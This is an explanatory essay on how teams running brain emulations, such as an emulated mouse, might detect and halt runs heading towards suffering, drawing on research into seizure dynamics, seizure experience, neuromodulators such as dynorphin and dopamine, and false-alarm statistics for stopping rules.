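Researchers can correct for missing neurons by comparing spike counts across many delays. If r(k) is the slope of the line that predicts the count k steps later from the count now, then r(k) = b·mᵏ. The missing neurons shrink every slope by the same factor, b, but don't change how fast the slopes fall as the delay increases. With m = 0.9 and b = 0.05, for example, the first three slopes are 0.045, 0.0405 and about 0.0365. Each is 0.9 times the one before, so a researcher can recover m without knowing b.

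Wilting and Priesemann (2019), in *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task, the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat, and the hippocampus of rats looking for food. They found values of m from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.98. In 14 of the 21 recordings, the slopes fell as the equation predicts. Wilting and Priesemann suggest that the cortex keeps a margin large enough to make seizures unlikely but small enough to keep it sensitive to weak signals.

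These results rule out a universal alarm level for emulation teams, because an alarm at 0.99 would go off in some healthy animals and one at 1 would leave no margin. The value also depends on the time step. The same activity gives 0.98 with 4-millisecond steps and 0.99 with 2-millisecond steps, so setting the alarm on the time constant is safer.

Wilting and Priesemann cite a study of the visual cortex in awake mice in which activity faded with a time constant of about 12 milliseconds, equivalent to an m of 0.72. Under anaesthesia, the same study found time constants of several hundred milliseconds. An m of 0.95 in the visual cortex of an awake emulated mouse would therefore be far above normal, even though it is lower than every value from the monkeys, cat and rats. The alarm level has to be based on reference animals and set separately for each brain region and each state, such as waking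 or sleep.

A team can count every spike in an emulation, so unrecorded neurons are a problem only when it compares the result with a living animal. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* has already calculated m from 15 seconds of simulated activity. But m is an average, so estimating it reliably takes time. In a simple process that follows the equation above, the standard error of m is roughly √((1 − m²)/n), where n is the number of steps. At m = 0.98, one second of data gives an error of about 0.013, which is too large to distinguish 0.98 from 1 with confidence. Ten seconds reduces the error to 0.004, but at m = 1.02 activity would grow 140-fold in the first second. The branching ratio can reveal a slow approach to instability, but to catch a sudden one, the team also needs an alarm that responds directly to a jump in firing or synchrony.

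### Simulated cortex that had to be tuned

In large models, small changes can alter a network's behaviour. In 2015 Henry Markram's group at the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct brain tissue in software, simulated a slice of rat cortex with about 140,000 neurons and varied the calcium in the fluid around the cells. Calcium makes synapses release their transmitter more reliably. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, which uses the same group's model, explains that this effect is stronger at excitatory synapses than at inhibitory ones, so extra calcium shifts the balance towards excitation.

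At a calcium concentration of 2 millimolar, typical of experiments on brain slices in a dish, the simulated neurons burst together about once a second. At 1 millimolar, closer to the level in a living brain, they fired irregularly and out of step. The group then recorded from real slices and saw the same change. In the model, the switch came abruptly, just above 1.25 millimolar. The level ranged from 1.23 to 1.31 across five versions built with data from different rats, so an alarm tuned to one version might go off too early or too late in another.

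In the high-calcium state, activating as few as four incoming fibres set off a response that spread across the whole simulated tissue, but in the low-calcium state the response stayed local. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE* describes a version of the model in different software. That version also changed from synchronous to asynchronous activity when the researchers lowered the calcium, so the switch is less likely to be a quirk of one program.

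Synchronous bursts are not necessarily seizures, because healthy brains also produce slow, synchronised waves in deep sleep. In the invented experiment on a sleep drug, a crude synchrony alarm might go off every time the virtual mouse slept deeply. The experimenter would need recordings of sleeping mice to calibrate it.

A much larger successor, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), needed tuning before it behaved like living cortex. It modelled most of the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. At first it produced no activity because it lacked the input this area normally receives from the rest of the brain. When the researchers gave every neuron the same artificial input, either some groups of cells became highly active while others stayed silent, or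 the entire network fired in a burst.

Isbister and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adjusts the input to each group of cells until its firing rate reaches a target. Finding the first set of workable inputs took five rounds of ten 6.5-second simulations. Of the 60 resulting settings, only the one with the highest calcium level, the least noise in the input and the highest target firing rates produced network-wide bursts. The researchers say that such bursts may be characteristic of epilepsy.

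A team that tunes a mouse emulation in this way will probably go through many unstable versions before one is ready for an experiment. Seizures may therefore be most likely during calibration, which the team thinks of as debugging. A stopping rule that begins with the first proper experiment would miss them, which matters for welfare if any version can suffer.

### Can anyone see a seizure coming?

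If the brain approached instability gradually before a seizure, m should rise and give some warning. *Assessing criticality in pre-seizure single-neuron activity of human epileptic cortex* (Hagemann, Wilting and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 20 people with focal epilepsy, in which seizures start in one part of the brain. Electrodes on both sides of the brain recorded single neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. The researchers tracked m in 80-second windows over the last ten minutes before seizures.

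They found no consistent rise in m. It did not differ significantly between the last five minutes and the five before, and it did not become more variable. The side where the seizures began was not generally closer to instability either. In the hippocampus, it was slightly further away, perhaps because repeated seizures had destroyed some of the connections.

This weakens the case for an alarm based on m but doesn't rule it out. Hagemann and colleagues note that the change may happen in less than 80 seconds, over hours or days, or in a small group of neurons that the electrodes missed. They cite a study of 12 patients in which a related warning sign rose before seizures in four, fell in four and did not change significantly in four. A team that can see every neuron in an emulation could at least rule out missed neurons as the explanation.

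The evidence is more consistent once a seizure is under way, so researchers can recognise runaway excitation much better than they can foresee it. According to *A scoping review for building a criticality-based conceptual framework*, the studies of brain activity during seizures all point to an unstable state. *Microscale Neuronal Activity Collectively Drives Chaotic and Inflexible Dynamics at the Macroscale* recorded neurons across the whole brain during drug-induced seizures and found that cascades of activity became larger and longer.

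Many groups have tried to predict seizures without relying on a theory of what causes them. They typically train a program on recordings from just before seizures and from times when no seizure is near. The program then estimates the risk from new recordings and raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold. *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting* describes a realistic way to score such a program. The program monitors several days of continuous recordings, and each alarm starts a 30-minute warning. The researchers report both the sensitivity and the share of time spent under warning, because a program that warned constantly would catch every seizure.

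*Enhancing seizure prediction using a DC-SA-EBiLSTM framework with self-attention mechanism* (2026) tested a neural network on seizures left out of its training data. The network predicted every seizure in 8 of 11 patients and between 83% and 89% of seizures in the other three. The warning came 30.5 minutes before the seizure on average, but false alarms varied from none in two patients to 0.907 an hour in another.

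That last figure amounts to about 22 false alarms a day. For a patient with one seizure a day, at most about 4% of the alarms would be genuine, even if the program caught every seizure. The same rate would cause five or six unnecessary pauses in a six-hour emulation run.

Other evidence suggests performance may be worse outside such tests. *EEG-Based Seizure Prediction Approaches Within Clinically Relevant Pre-seizure Windows*, a 2026 systematic review, rates many of the studies it covers as having an unclear or high risk of bias. Some don't report false alarms clearly, or don't explain how they kept pieces of the same recording from appearing in both the training and test data. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology*, a 2019 study of dogs with natural epilepsy and implanted electrodes reached a sensitivity of about 79%, with warnings active for little of the time.

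Another approach is to disturb the brain slightly and measure its response. *Seizure forecasting by tracking cortical response to electrical stimulation* (2025) reports promising results, but from a small group of patients with only one seizure each. This approach would suit an emulation because a team could deliver the test pulse to a copy and leave the main run undisturbed. However, a pulse strong enough to reveal instability could cause a seizure in the copy, which is a concern if the emulation might suffer.

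### What seizures feel like

*How to Assess Ictal Consciousness?* (Johanson, Valli and Revonsuo, 2011) distinguishes how aware and responsive a person is during a seizure (the level of consciousness) from what the person experiences (the contents of consciousness). Generalised seizures, which involve both sides of the brain, usually abolish awareness, especially when they cause convulsions. So although clonic convulsions predicted death well in the OECD's rats, they may be a poor guide to what an animal is feeling while it convulses.

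Focal seizures are different because much of the brain may still be working normally. They often begin with an aura, which only the patient notices. *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* reports that auras last from a few seconds to two or three minutes, and gives examples such as fear rising from the stomach, imaginary smells and intrusive thoughts. The seizure may stop there, or it may spread until the person loses consciousness.

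In *Out-of-body experiences associated with seizures*, researchers interviewed 100 patients, and 55 recalled some experience connected with their seizures, mostly as brief fragments. Of these, 39 placed it in an aura just before the seizure, 30 during the seizure and 25 just afterwards, and some chose more than one. Forty-four patients reported emotions, including feeling scared, anxious, sad or threatened.

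The other 45 patients may have experienced nothing, or they may have forgotten what they experienced. *Ictal fear of death with preserved context dependent speech and postictal amnesia* (2026) describes a man who, during his seizures, begged to be held and said he was "fighting life and death". He had amnesia afterwards, so a later interview alone would not have revealed his terror. Studies that rely on memory probably underestimate how often seizures are distressing.

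Where a seizure starts doesn't reliably predict how it feels. The occipital lobe mainly processes vision, but *Occipital Lobe Epilepsy With Ictal Fear* describes a ten-year-old boy whose seizures caused panic, shouting and a racing heart for one or two minutes while he remained conscious. An emulation team therefore couldn't safely ignore bursts outside the circuits it associates with fear.

Abnormal excitation doesn't always hurt, and some seizures are pleasant. *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* describes about 20 patients at hospitals in Geneva and Marseille whose auras brought physical well-being and a sense of great mental clarity. Nearly all had intensely positive feelings, although some were afraid that a convulsion would follow. These cases seem to be rare.

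Sandberg's view that an emulation having a seizure is probably not conscious fits generalised seizures much better than focal ones. A mouse presumably doesn't think about dying, as the man who begged to be held did, but fear rising from the stomach, or panic with a racing heart, doesn't seem to require such thoughts. If an emulated mouse can feel anything, a focal seizure could plausibly make it suffer, though that is far from certain.

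Like drift, the sign would miss many other cases of suffering. A mouse with a painful wound, or one terrified of a cat, can have a normal branching ratio.

### Build-up, seizure and aftermath

The patient studies suggest that the greatest danger lies in the early, focal part of a seizure, while the person is still aware. During the build-up before this, m may be closer to 1, but patients often notice nothing. Once a seizure has generalised, there is probably less experience of any kind. The danger returns as the person regains awareness. The boy with occipital seizures sometimes had a headache, eye pain, abdominal pain and nausea afterwards, and a quarter of the patients in the interview study recalled experiences from this period.

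A team should measure lead time to the first local seizure activity, not to the generalised seizure that may follow. Neurologists regard an aura as the first stage of a seizure, although patients speak of it as coming before. If a team used the generalised seizure as its endpoint, small local bursts that began 30 seconds earlier would look like an excellent early sign. But those 30 seconds may be the most frightening part, and an alarm that waited until the bursts began to spread would go off in the middle of it.

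An alarm at the start of a seizure might give almost no warning, but an emulation needs less warning than a patient. A patient needs minutes to take medicine or get off a ladder, while a computer can pause an emulation almost at once. If an automatic alarm takes half a simulated second to recognise a local seizure that would have caused 20 seconds of fear, a pause prevents at least 19.5 of those seconds. The weak record of seizure prediction therefore matters less here than in medicine, provided the alarm can recognise the start of a seizure.

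The start of a seizure may be hard to recognise. In one of his seizures, the man who begged to be held began blinking about 40 seconds before the electrical recording showed it. Access to every simulated neuron might remove that delay, but the team couldn't be sure it had without a record of when a mouse begins to feel something.

If the alarm goes off too late, pausing the emulation only postpones the aftermath, because the saved state is that of a brain during or just after a seizure. The team can instead go back to a checkpoint from before the bursts, but it would have to correct the cause first, because an identical run would lead to the same seizure.

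## Neuromodulator imbalance

The brain's chemistry often changes over minutes or hours, whereas a seizure can develop within seconds. An emulation team might therefore notice a slow, harmful change in dopamine, serotonin or an opioid peptide in time to pause. This sign also seems more closely tied to feeling than drift or runaway excitation, because drugs that act on these chemicals change people's moods. But most brain models leave the chemistry out, and the same chemical can accompany very different feelings.

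### What a wiring diagram doesn't show

Most synapses use fast transmitters such as glutamate, which open channels in the receiving neuron for a few milliseconds. Neuromodulators mostly trigger slower chemical reactions inside the cell, with effects that can last from seconds to hours. They can also spread to neurons that have no connection with the one that released them.

The best-studied example is the crab's stomach, which a cluster of about 27 neurons drives with two rhythms, a fast one that runs all the time and a slower one that comes and goes. Depending on which neuromodulators are present, some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other and some synapses stop having any effect, although the wiring stays the same. In *Beyond the connectome* (2012), the neurobiologist Cornelia Bargmann concluded that every wiring diagram contains several circuits, some active and some latent at any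 moment. Eve Marder, who has spent decades studying the crab's stomach neurons, similarly described the connectome in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) as a minimal structure from which neuromodulators build the working circuit.

Electron microscopy reveals little about receptors, so Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) had to map neuromodulator signaling in the worm *C. elegans* separately, using gene-expression data on which cells make a neuromodulator and which make its receptors. Such a map shows which cells can signal to which others, but not how much of the neuromodulator is present.

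Software can predict a neuron's transmitter from microscope images, but it makes mistakes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a fly model of 172,433 neurons built from such predictions. One large cell inhibits odour-coding neurons in a real fly but excites them in the model, because the software assigned it the wrong transmitter. A similar mistake could give an emulated mouse too many or too few dopamine neurons.

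Matching the animal's electrical activity doesn't solve the problem. In *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, Marder (2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to the crab's rhythms vary two- to sixfold between animals, although the rhythms are similar. All the crabs coped well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, and the differences showed only when extreme changes made the rhythms crash. An emulated mouse whose neurons fire normally could likewise respond abnormally to simulated serotonin.

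### How models represent the chemistry

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale that runs from no neuromodulation, through one modulator and then several, to interacting systems with feedback, and they say that models still largely omit neuromodulation. In the fly model from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (an insect relative of noradrenaline) excite their targets like any other excitatory cell. The Eon fly inherits this simplification.

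The omission did surprisingly little harm to the model's predictions about feeding and grooming. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. So good predictions of simple behaviour don't show that a model has the right chemistry, or any chemistry.

A second approach is to build a neuromodulator's effects into fixed settings. A modeller who wants an alert cortex might make the neurons slightly easier to excite, as acetylcholine does in an awake animal, and leave them that way for the whole run. Modellers sometimes do this unintentionally. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of mouse visual cortex has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and its builders adjusted the connections until the firing matched recordings from living mice. The model's connection strengths presumably now include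 the effects of any neuromodulators active in those mice.

Other models let the signal vary but don't track a concentration. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) added learning to a fly model in which "dopamine" is the average firing rate of 12 neurons. When these neurons fire during an odour, the connections that carry the fly's response to that odour weaken. The model has no pain sensors, so Asis delivered punishment by driving the 12 neurons directly, at 100 spikes a second. After 30 pairings of odour and punishment, the neurons that promote approach responded to the odour with 0.3 spikes a second, down from 11.3. An alarm for high dopamine would have gone off at every punishment, but only because the experimenter was driving the neurons it measured.

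Models of mammal brains can also include a neuromodulator whose level varies. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model of the cortex and striatum in which bursts of acetylcholine make the model's choices more variable early in learning. As the model learns, its other circuits suppress these bursts. The researchers have since added more neuromodulators and begun testing simulated drugs.

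The most realistic approach is to track the concentration of each chemical as neurons release it and other processes remove it. The choice of approach determines what an imbalance could be:

| How the model represents a neuromodulator | What an imbalance could mean |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | Nothing, because there is no level to measure |
| A fixed setting | The setting was wrong from the start, or no longer suits what the animal is doing |
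| The firing of the neurons that release it | These neurons fire too much or too little for the situation |
| A concentration with release and clearance | The level, or its effect on receptors, leaves the normal range |

If a neuromodulator setting is fixed, an alarm triggered by changes in it will never go off. If the setting suits a sleeping mouse but the virtual mouse is awake, the imbalance lasts for the whole run.

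### A wrong clearance rate

In the simplest model of a concentration, C, neurons release the chemical at a rate r, and the brain removes a fixed fraction, k, of whatever is there each second:

dC/dt = r − kC

The level stops changing when release equals removal, which happens at C = r/k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that neurons release 20 nanomolar per second and k is 2 per second. The level settles at 10 nanomolar. If the modeller enters 1 for k by mistake, it settles at 20 instead. Starting from 10, it follows

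C(t) = 20 − 10e^(−t)

and covers half of the remaining distance every 0.7 seconds.

A burst of release would also raise the level, but only briefly. The excess from a wrong clearance rate lasts because release and removal now balance at 20 nanomolar. A neuron that releases twice the correct amount produces the same lasting excess, so the team can't identify the cause from the level alone. They can instead add a small pulse of the chemical to a copy and measure how fast the pulse fades. Whatever the rate of release, half of the pulse disappears in 0.35 seconds if k is right and in 0.7 seconds if k is wrong.

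In a real brain, proteins called transporters do much of the clearance by pumping the chemical back into cells. They can work only up to a maximum rate, which makes modelling mistakes more serious. If neurons normally release dopamine at half that rate, a modeller who halves the maximum leaves no spare capacity. The transporters then never quite keep up, and the dopamine level climbs without limit.

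Homeostasis limits such faults in living brains, but an emulation may lack it. Mice bred to have about 10% of the normal number of dopamine transporters had about 70% more dopamine than normal outside their cells. By the simple equation, they would have had ten times the normal level if transporters did all the clearing. The rise was smaller partly because the neurons released less dopamine each time.

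### Finding the normal range

Researchers can measure neuromodulators in living mice with fluorescent sensors, which are engineered proteins that glow more brightly when they bind a particular chemical. Zanichelli and colleagues list sensors for dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline, histamine and acetylcholine in mice, and for several peptides, including dynorphins, enkephalins and oxytocin. But studies have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, and most of them can't yet be measured this way.

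The sensors respond quickly, often within a second, but they mainly show relative changes, because a mouse whose cells make more of the sensor will glow more brightly at the same concentration. The older method, microdialysis, comes closer to measuring the concentration itself. A thin probe in the brain collects molecules through a membrane, and a laboratory analyses the fluid. Each sample usually covers several minutes, so brief changes barely affect the average. If dopamine rose from 10 to 100 nanomolar for one second, the ten-minute average would be 10.15 nanomolar.

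To compare simulated concentrations fairly with recordings, an emulation team could calculate how brightly a sensor would have glowed at each concentration, or average the concentration over ten minutes to match microdialysis samples. The two methods work best together because microdialysis can establish the baseline level and sensors can show how the level changes around it.

As with the branching ratio, the normal range differs between waking and sleep. Serotonin neurons fire much less during sleep, so the fall in serotonin in the hypothetical sleep-drug experiment would be normal in a sleeping mouse but unusual in a walking one, where the drug itself may be the cause.

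### Dynorphin and feeling bad

An abnormal neuromodulator level matters for welfare only if it accompanies a bad state. Some of the best evidence of such a link concerns dynorphin, an opioid peptide that acts mainly on the kappa-opioid receptor. Morphine, which many people find pleasant, acts mainly on the mu-opioid receptor.

In 1986 Andreas Pfeiffer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a drug that activates kappa opioid receptors. Only one of the drug's two mirror-image forms acts on opioid receptors. Volunteers given that form reported feeling bad and having distorted perceptions, more strongly at higher doses. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, counteracted these effects, and the other form didn't produce them, so the receptors were probably responsible.

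Benjamin Land and colleagues tested the natural peptide, dynorphin, in mice in 2008. Normal mice later avoided an odour that had been present while they received foot shocks or had to swim. Mice without the dynorphin gene did not avoid it, and neither did mice that had received a drug to block kappa receptors. Dynorphin therefore seems to help make stress aversive. The test measured avoidance rather than feelings, but together with the human results it makes dynorphin a plausible sign of distress.

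Dynorphin's effect can depend on where in the brain it is released. In 2015 Ream Al-Hasani and colleagues used light to activate dynorphin neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Activating cells in the lower part of its outer shell made mice avoid the place where it happened, while activating cells in the upper part made them seek the place out. Both effects depended on kappa receptors. A team that logged only the average dynorphin level in the nucleus accumbens couldn't tell these opposite cases apart.

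Blocking the receptor has also helped patients less than many researchers hoped. In March 2025 Johnson & Johnson ended its late-stage programme for aticaprant, a kappa blocker, as an add-on treatment for depression because it wasn't effective enough. Dynorphin may still contribute to feeling bad, but people can evidently be miserable for reasons that a kappa blocker doesn't address.

### Akathisia

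Akathisia is inner restlessness, often with an urge to keep moving, and it can be extremely distressing. It is a common side effect of antipsychotic drugs that block dopamine receptors. Theodore Van Putten and colleagues reported in 1984 that 40% of their patients developed it within six hours of a single 5-milligram dose of haloperidol. On 10 milligrams a night, 75% had it within a week.

In 1977 the psychiatrists Robert Belmaker and David Wald described how an injection of 5 milligrams of haloperidol had affected each of them. Within ten minutes, their thinking and movements slowed markedly and they felt a profound inner restlessness. They couldn't bring themselves to read or make a telephone call, but they could if someone told them to. They weren't sleepy, and both had severe anxiety. An observer might have noticed only that they were slow and cooperative. The sample was only two people,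 and both knew what they had taken.

Doctors now rate akathisia on a scale that Thomas Barnes published in 1989, which scores visible restlessness, awareness of it and distress separately. Some patients are distressed but show little restlessness, while others fidget without feeling restless. A mouse can't report awareness or distress. If mice can have akathisia, a mouse distressed by haloperidol might look calm, because the drug makes mice move less. In an emulated mouse, the chemistry could reveal a risk that isn't visible in its behaviour.

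The team would have to measure how many receptors dopamine activates, because haloperidol blocks dopamine receptors without lowering dopamine. Neurons may release more dopamine at first. Suppose dopamine normally activates half of its receptors. The drug then blocks 80% of all the receptors, and the dopamine level doubles in response. Dopamine would now activate about two-thirds of the remaining 20%, or 13% of the total. An alarm based on concentration would show twice the normal dopamine level, although dopamine's effect had fallen to about a quarter of normal.

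In a study published in 2000, Shitij Kapur and colleagues gave haloperidol to 22 patients with a first episode of schizophrenia, randomly assigned to 1 or 2.5 milligrams a day, and used brain scans to measure what share of their D2 dopamine receptors the drug blocked. Movement-related side effects became much more likely when that share exceeded 78%. An emulation that models receptors could log the share blocked in every simulated cell. The 78% threshold comes from people and might be wrong for mice.

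### Wanting without liking

Dopamine neurons respond to rewards, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that dopamine levels are not a measure of pleasure or misery. He separates "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it.

To measure liking, Kent Berridge and his colleagues put a few drops of liquid in a rat's mouth and film its face. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter quinine, much as human babies do. In experiments Berridge and Terry Robinson published in 1998, a toxin destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in two of the rats' reward-related brain regions. The rats stopped eating on their own, but they still licked their lips at sugar and gaped at quinine.

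In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues found that more dopamine increased wanting in mice without increasing liking. Mice with few dopamine transporters, and therefore more dopamine, ate and drank more than normal mice and ran to a sweet reward with fewer pauses, but they showed no more signs of liking when they tasted sugar.

The faces may be reflexes, since rats still make them when a cut separates the brainstem from the rest of the brain. In that case, they wouldn't show what the rats without dopamine felt. But in small studies, people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, generally rate sweet tastes about as pleasant as other people do, which also suggests that pleasure can survive a loss of dopamine.

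Opioids are more closely tied to liking, but their effect also depends on location. Drugs that activate mu-opioid receptors increase a rat's liking for sugar when researchers inject them into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens. Injections elsewhere in the same region can make the rat eat more without seeming to like the food more.

Dopamine is still relevant to welfare. An emulated mouse with far too much dopamine might spend hours pursuing something that gives it no pleasure, and Belmaker and Wald found a dopamine blocker very unpleasant. But a dopamine reading alone doesn't show whether the mouse feels good or bad.

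### How good a warning it would give

Chemicals that clear slowly could give a much longer warning than spikes. Suppose the brain clears a peptide at 0.002 per second, and the modeller enters 0.001. The level again rises toward twice its normal value, reaching 1.5 times normal after about 12 minutes and 1.9 times after 38. If harm began at 1.9 times normal, an alarm at 1.5 times would give 27 simulated minutes of warning. For the faster chemical with a k of 1, the warning would be 1.6 seconds.

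Nobody knows where harm begins. If dynorphin makes a mouse feel bad as soon as it reaches certain receptors, a rise in dynorphin is already part of the suffering and gives no warning of it. Haloperidol took only ten minutes to affect Belmaker and Wald. In a drug experiment, the earliest sign may be the simulated dose, which the team knows about in advance.

False alarms are likely to be common. If a team tracks five neuromodulators in 20 brain regions, it has 100 levels to watch. With 99% bands like the one for drift, about one level will be outside its band at any moment even if nothing is wrong. The team could widen the bands, but it would then miss smaller imbalances.

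An unusual neuromodulator level may also have no unusual effect. *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* describes metamodulation, in which one modulator controls whether another has any effect. *Degeneracy and stability in neural circuits of dopamine and serotonin neuromodulators* uses models to show that different arrangements of dopamine and serotonin neurons can affect their target areas in the same way. The effect can also depend on timing. In one version of the fly model by Asis, dopamine weakens a connection if it arrives after an odour and strengthens it if it arrives before.

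A neuromodulator reading is most useful when it is specific. Strong activation of kappa receptors in the lower part of the accumbens shell, or a drug that blocks 80% of D2 receptors, gives a team some reason to suspect a bad state, while a general finding that serotonin is 30% below normal gives very little.

### Does leaving the chemistry out make an emulation safer?

If these chemicals contribute to suffering, leaving them out of an emulation might be a simple way to prevent it, much as Sandberg suggested leaving out the pain systems. Some evidence for this comes from the mice without dynorphin, which didn't learn to avoid an odour that accompanied foot shocks. An emulation without kappa receptors would lack at least this route to a bad state.

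But distress may still arise by other routes. The rats that had lost almost all their dopamine still gaped at quinine. Lacking a neuromodulator's effects may also cause distress, as in akathisia, the restlessness that dopamine-blocking drugs such as haloperidol can produce. A model that leaves out dopamine's effects might resemble a brain that has never had any dopamine. Such a brain might be incapable of distress, or it might be more like a brain on a permanent dose of haloperidol.

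When researchers cut off the supply of neuromodulators to the crab's stomach neurons, the circuit becomes less robust. But *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that the circuit recovers on its own if the supply stays off for long enough. If a rhythm can return without its usual chemicals, a harmful pattern of activity might also arise without the chemical that usually accompanies it.

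Fixed settings carry a different risk, because modellers may tune the emulation to a stressed animal. The recordings they use to tune a mouse model usually come from animals whose heads are held in place, which may be stressful. If stress chemicals changed how the neurons fired during the recording, a modeller who matched that firing could build the effects of stress into the model's connections without including the chemicals themselves. The chemicals would clear from the living mouse after the session, but their effects would stay in the emulation, and the team would have no abnormal chemical level to detect. This is speculation, but it's a good reason to tune a model with recordings from calm, well-habituated mice.

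Leaving out neuromodulators matters most in an otherwise detailed model. If a mouse emulation reproduces nearly everything else, including activity patterns that living mice show under stress, the omission seems more likely to hide the risk of suffering than to remove it. The team would also lose a way to relieve any suffering, because a simulated opioid painkiller does nothing in a brain without opioid receptors.

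## Turning the signs into a decision to halt

None of the three signs proves that an emulated mouse is about to suffer, so a team has to decide how much evidence justifies interrupting a run. That depends on how often the signs are false alarms, how much warning they give and how drastic the response is.

### Most alarms may be false

A warning sign needs a threshold, the reading at which the team halts the run. A low threshold catches more of the runs that are heading for distress, but it also interrupts more harmless ones.

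Suppose, with invented numbers, that distress arises in 1% of runs, and that a sign has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 10,000 runs, distress arises in 100, and the sign appears in 90 of them. It also appears in 5% of the other 9,900 runs, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are therefore true. If distress arose in 10% of runs, two-thirds of the alarms would be true.

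The team could raise the threshold or combine two signs. This table compares some options, again with invented numbers for 10,000 runs:

| Rule | Distressed runs caught (of 100) | Harmless runs interrupted (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sign | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One sign, higher threshold | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Either of two independent signs | 99 | 965 | 9% |
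| Both of two independent signs | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both of two related signs | 85 | 248 | 26% |

Requiring two independent signs raises the share of true alarms to 77%, but sensitivity falls to 81% because each sign misses some cases that the other catches. Signs are independent if a false alarm or a miss from one doesn't make the same error from the other more likely. In the last row, half of the false alarms from one sign coincide with false alarms from the other, and most of the increase in the share of true alarms disappears.

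Drift, runaway excitation and neuromodulator imbalance are unlikely to be independent. A seizure changes firing rates, which raises the drift score, and it can make neurons release more neuromodulators. A single badly chosen parameter could disturb all three. Healthy sleep brings synchronised waves and less serotonin, so it could set off two alarms if the team mistakenly compared the emulation with waking mice. All three signs can also miss the same suffering, since a painful wound might leave every reading normal.

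Practice runs on current models can show how often the signs give false alarms at the same time. But a 77% chance measured with simulated seizures would be the chance of a seizure, not of distress.

### A thousand chances to be wrong

The table treats each run as a single test, but a computer may check an emulation thousands of times during a run. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless run has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing 1,000 checks. About 63% of harmless runs would therefore be halted by mistake.

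To reduce that to 5%, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per check. It could raise the threshold or act only when two checks in a row are abnormal. If the checks are independent, the second rule would interrupt only about 0.1% of harmless runs.

Real checks are not independent, because a reading that is unusual now will probably still be unusual a moment later. False alarms still average one per 1,000 checks, but they cluster in fewer runs, so fewer than 63% of harmless runs are interrupted. However, this dependence also makes the two-in-a-row rule much less effective. The team should therefore measure false alarms over whole runs rather than extrapolate from the rate for a single check.

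### How much warning is enough

Waiting for a second abnormal reading uses up lead time. If L is the full lead time, d the time that the computer needs to recognise the sign, and a the time that it needs to act, then:

usable lead time = L − d − a

If the result is negative, the halt shortens the distress but doesn't prevent it.

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm, but the gain can be small. At a branching ratio of 1.02, as in the earlier example, activity doubles every 140 milliseconds. An alarm set at twice the normal level of activity therefore goes off only 280 milliseconds before one set at eight times normal, and the team may have to accept many more false alarms in exchange. If the sign is a slowly accumulating peptide, a lower threshold could give many minutes of extra warning.

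An average lead time can mislead too. Suppose a sign appears before distress in 90% of distressed runs, but in a third of those it appears less than half a second before. If the computer needs half a second to recognise the sign and pause, it prevents distress in only 60% of distressed runs and shortens it in another 30%. A team should report these figures separately, because a single sensitivity of 90% would hide the difference.

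### Puffs of air in people and mice

An alarm might have more time to halt an experiment if a brain registers an unpleasant event before it feels bad about it. Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, report evidence of two such stages in people and mice exposed to the puffs of air that eye doctors use to measure eye pressure. People called the puffs annoying and uncomfortable but not painful, according to Stanford University's *Study reveals how sensory experiences trigger lasting emotions* (2025).

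Four volunteers without implanted electrodes received puffs on two visits, once during a saline infusion and once during a ketamine infusion. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that, at lower doses, leaves people awake but emotionally detached. On saline, the volunteers blinked by reflex and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. On ketamine, they still blinked, but the longer closure shrank. They noticed the puffs but mostly stopped minding them. Five mice given ketamine also kept the reflex and lost much of the longer closure.

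The researchers then recorded from patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to help doctors find where their seizures began. After each puff, a strong, brief response spread through the brain within about 200 milliseconds. For roughly the next 700 milliseconds, activity persisted in a smaller set of circuits associated with emotion. Ketamine made this second phase fade sooner but left the first largely unchanged, though one analysis of the human recordings found that it also weakened some early activity in networks linked to emotion and attention.

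Kauvar and colleagues analysed only 7 of the 14 patients who had received comparable doses, choosing those whose longer eye closure fell significantly on ketamine and recovered afterwards. Some of the others may have been taking drugs that weaken ketamine's effects. Because the patients were selected this way, the recordings show what happened in the brain when ketamine blunted the response, but not how often it does so.

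In mice, the researchers could record single neurons and deliver more puffs. Over a series of eight puffs, a pattern of activity across many brain regions built up, then took tens of seconds to fade. In a separate test, mice sought a reward less after such a series. When the mice were on ketamine, each puff still caused a brief rise in the pattern, but the rises didn't build up.

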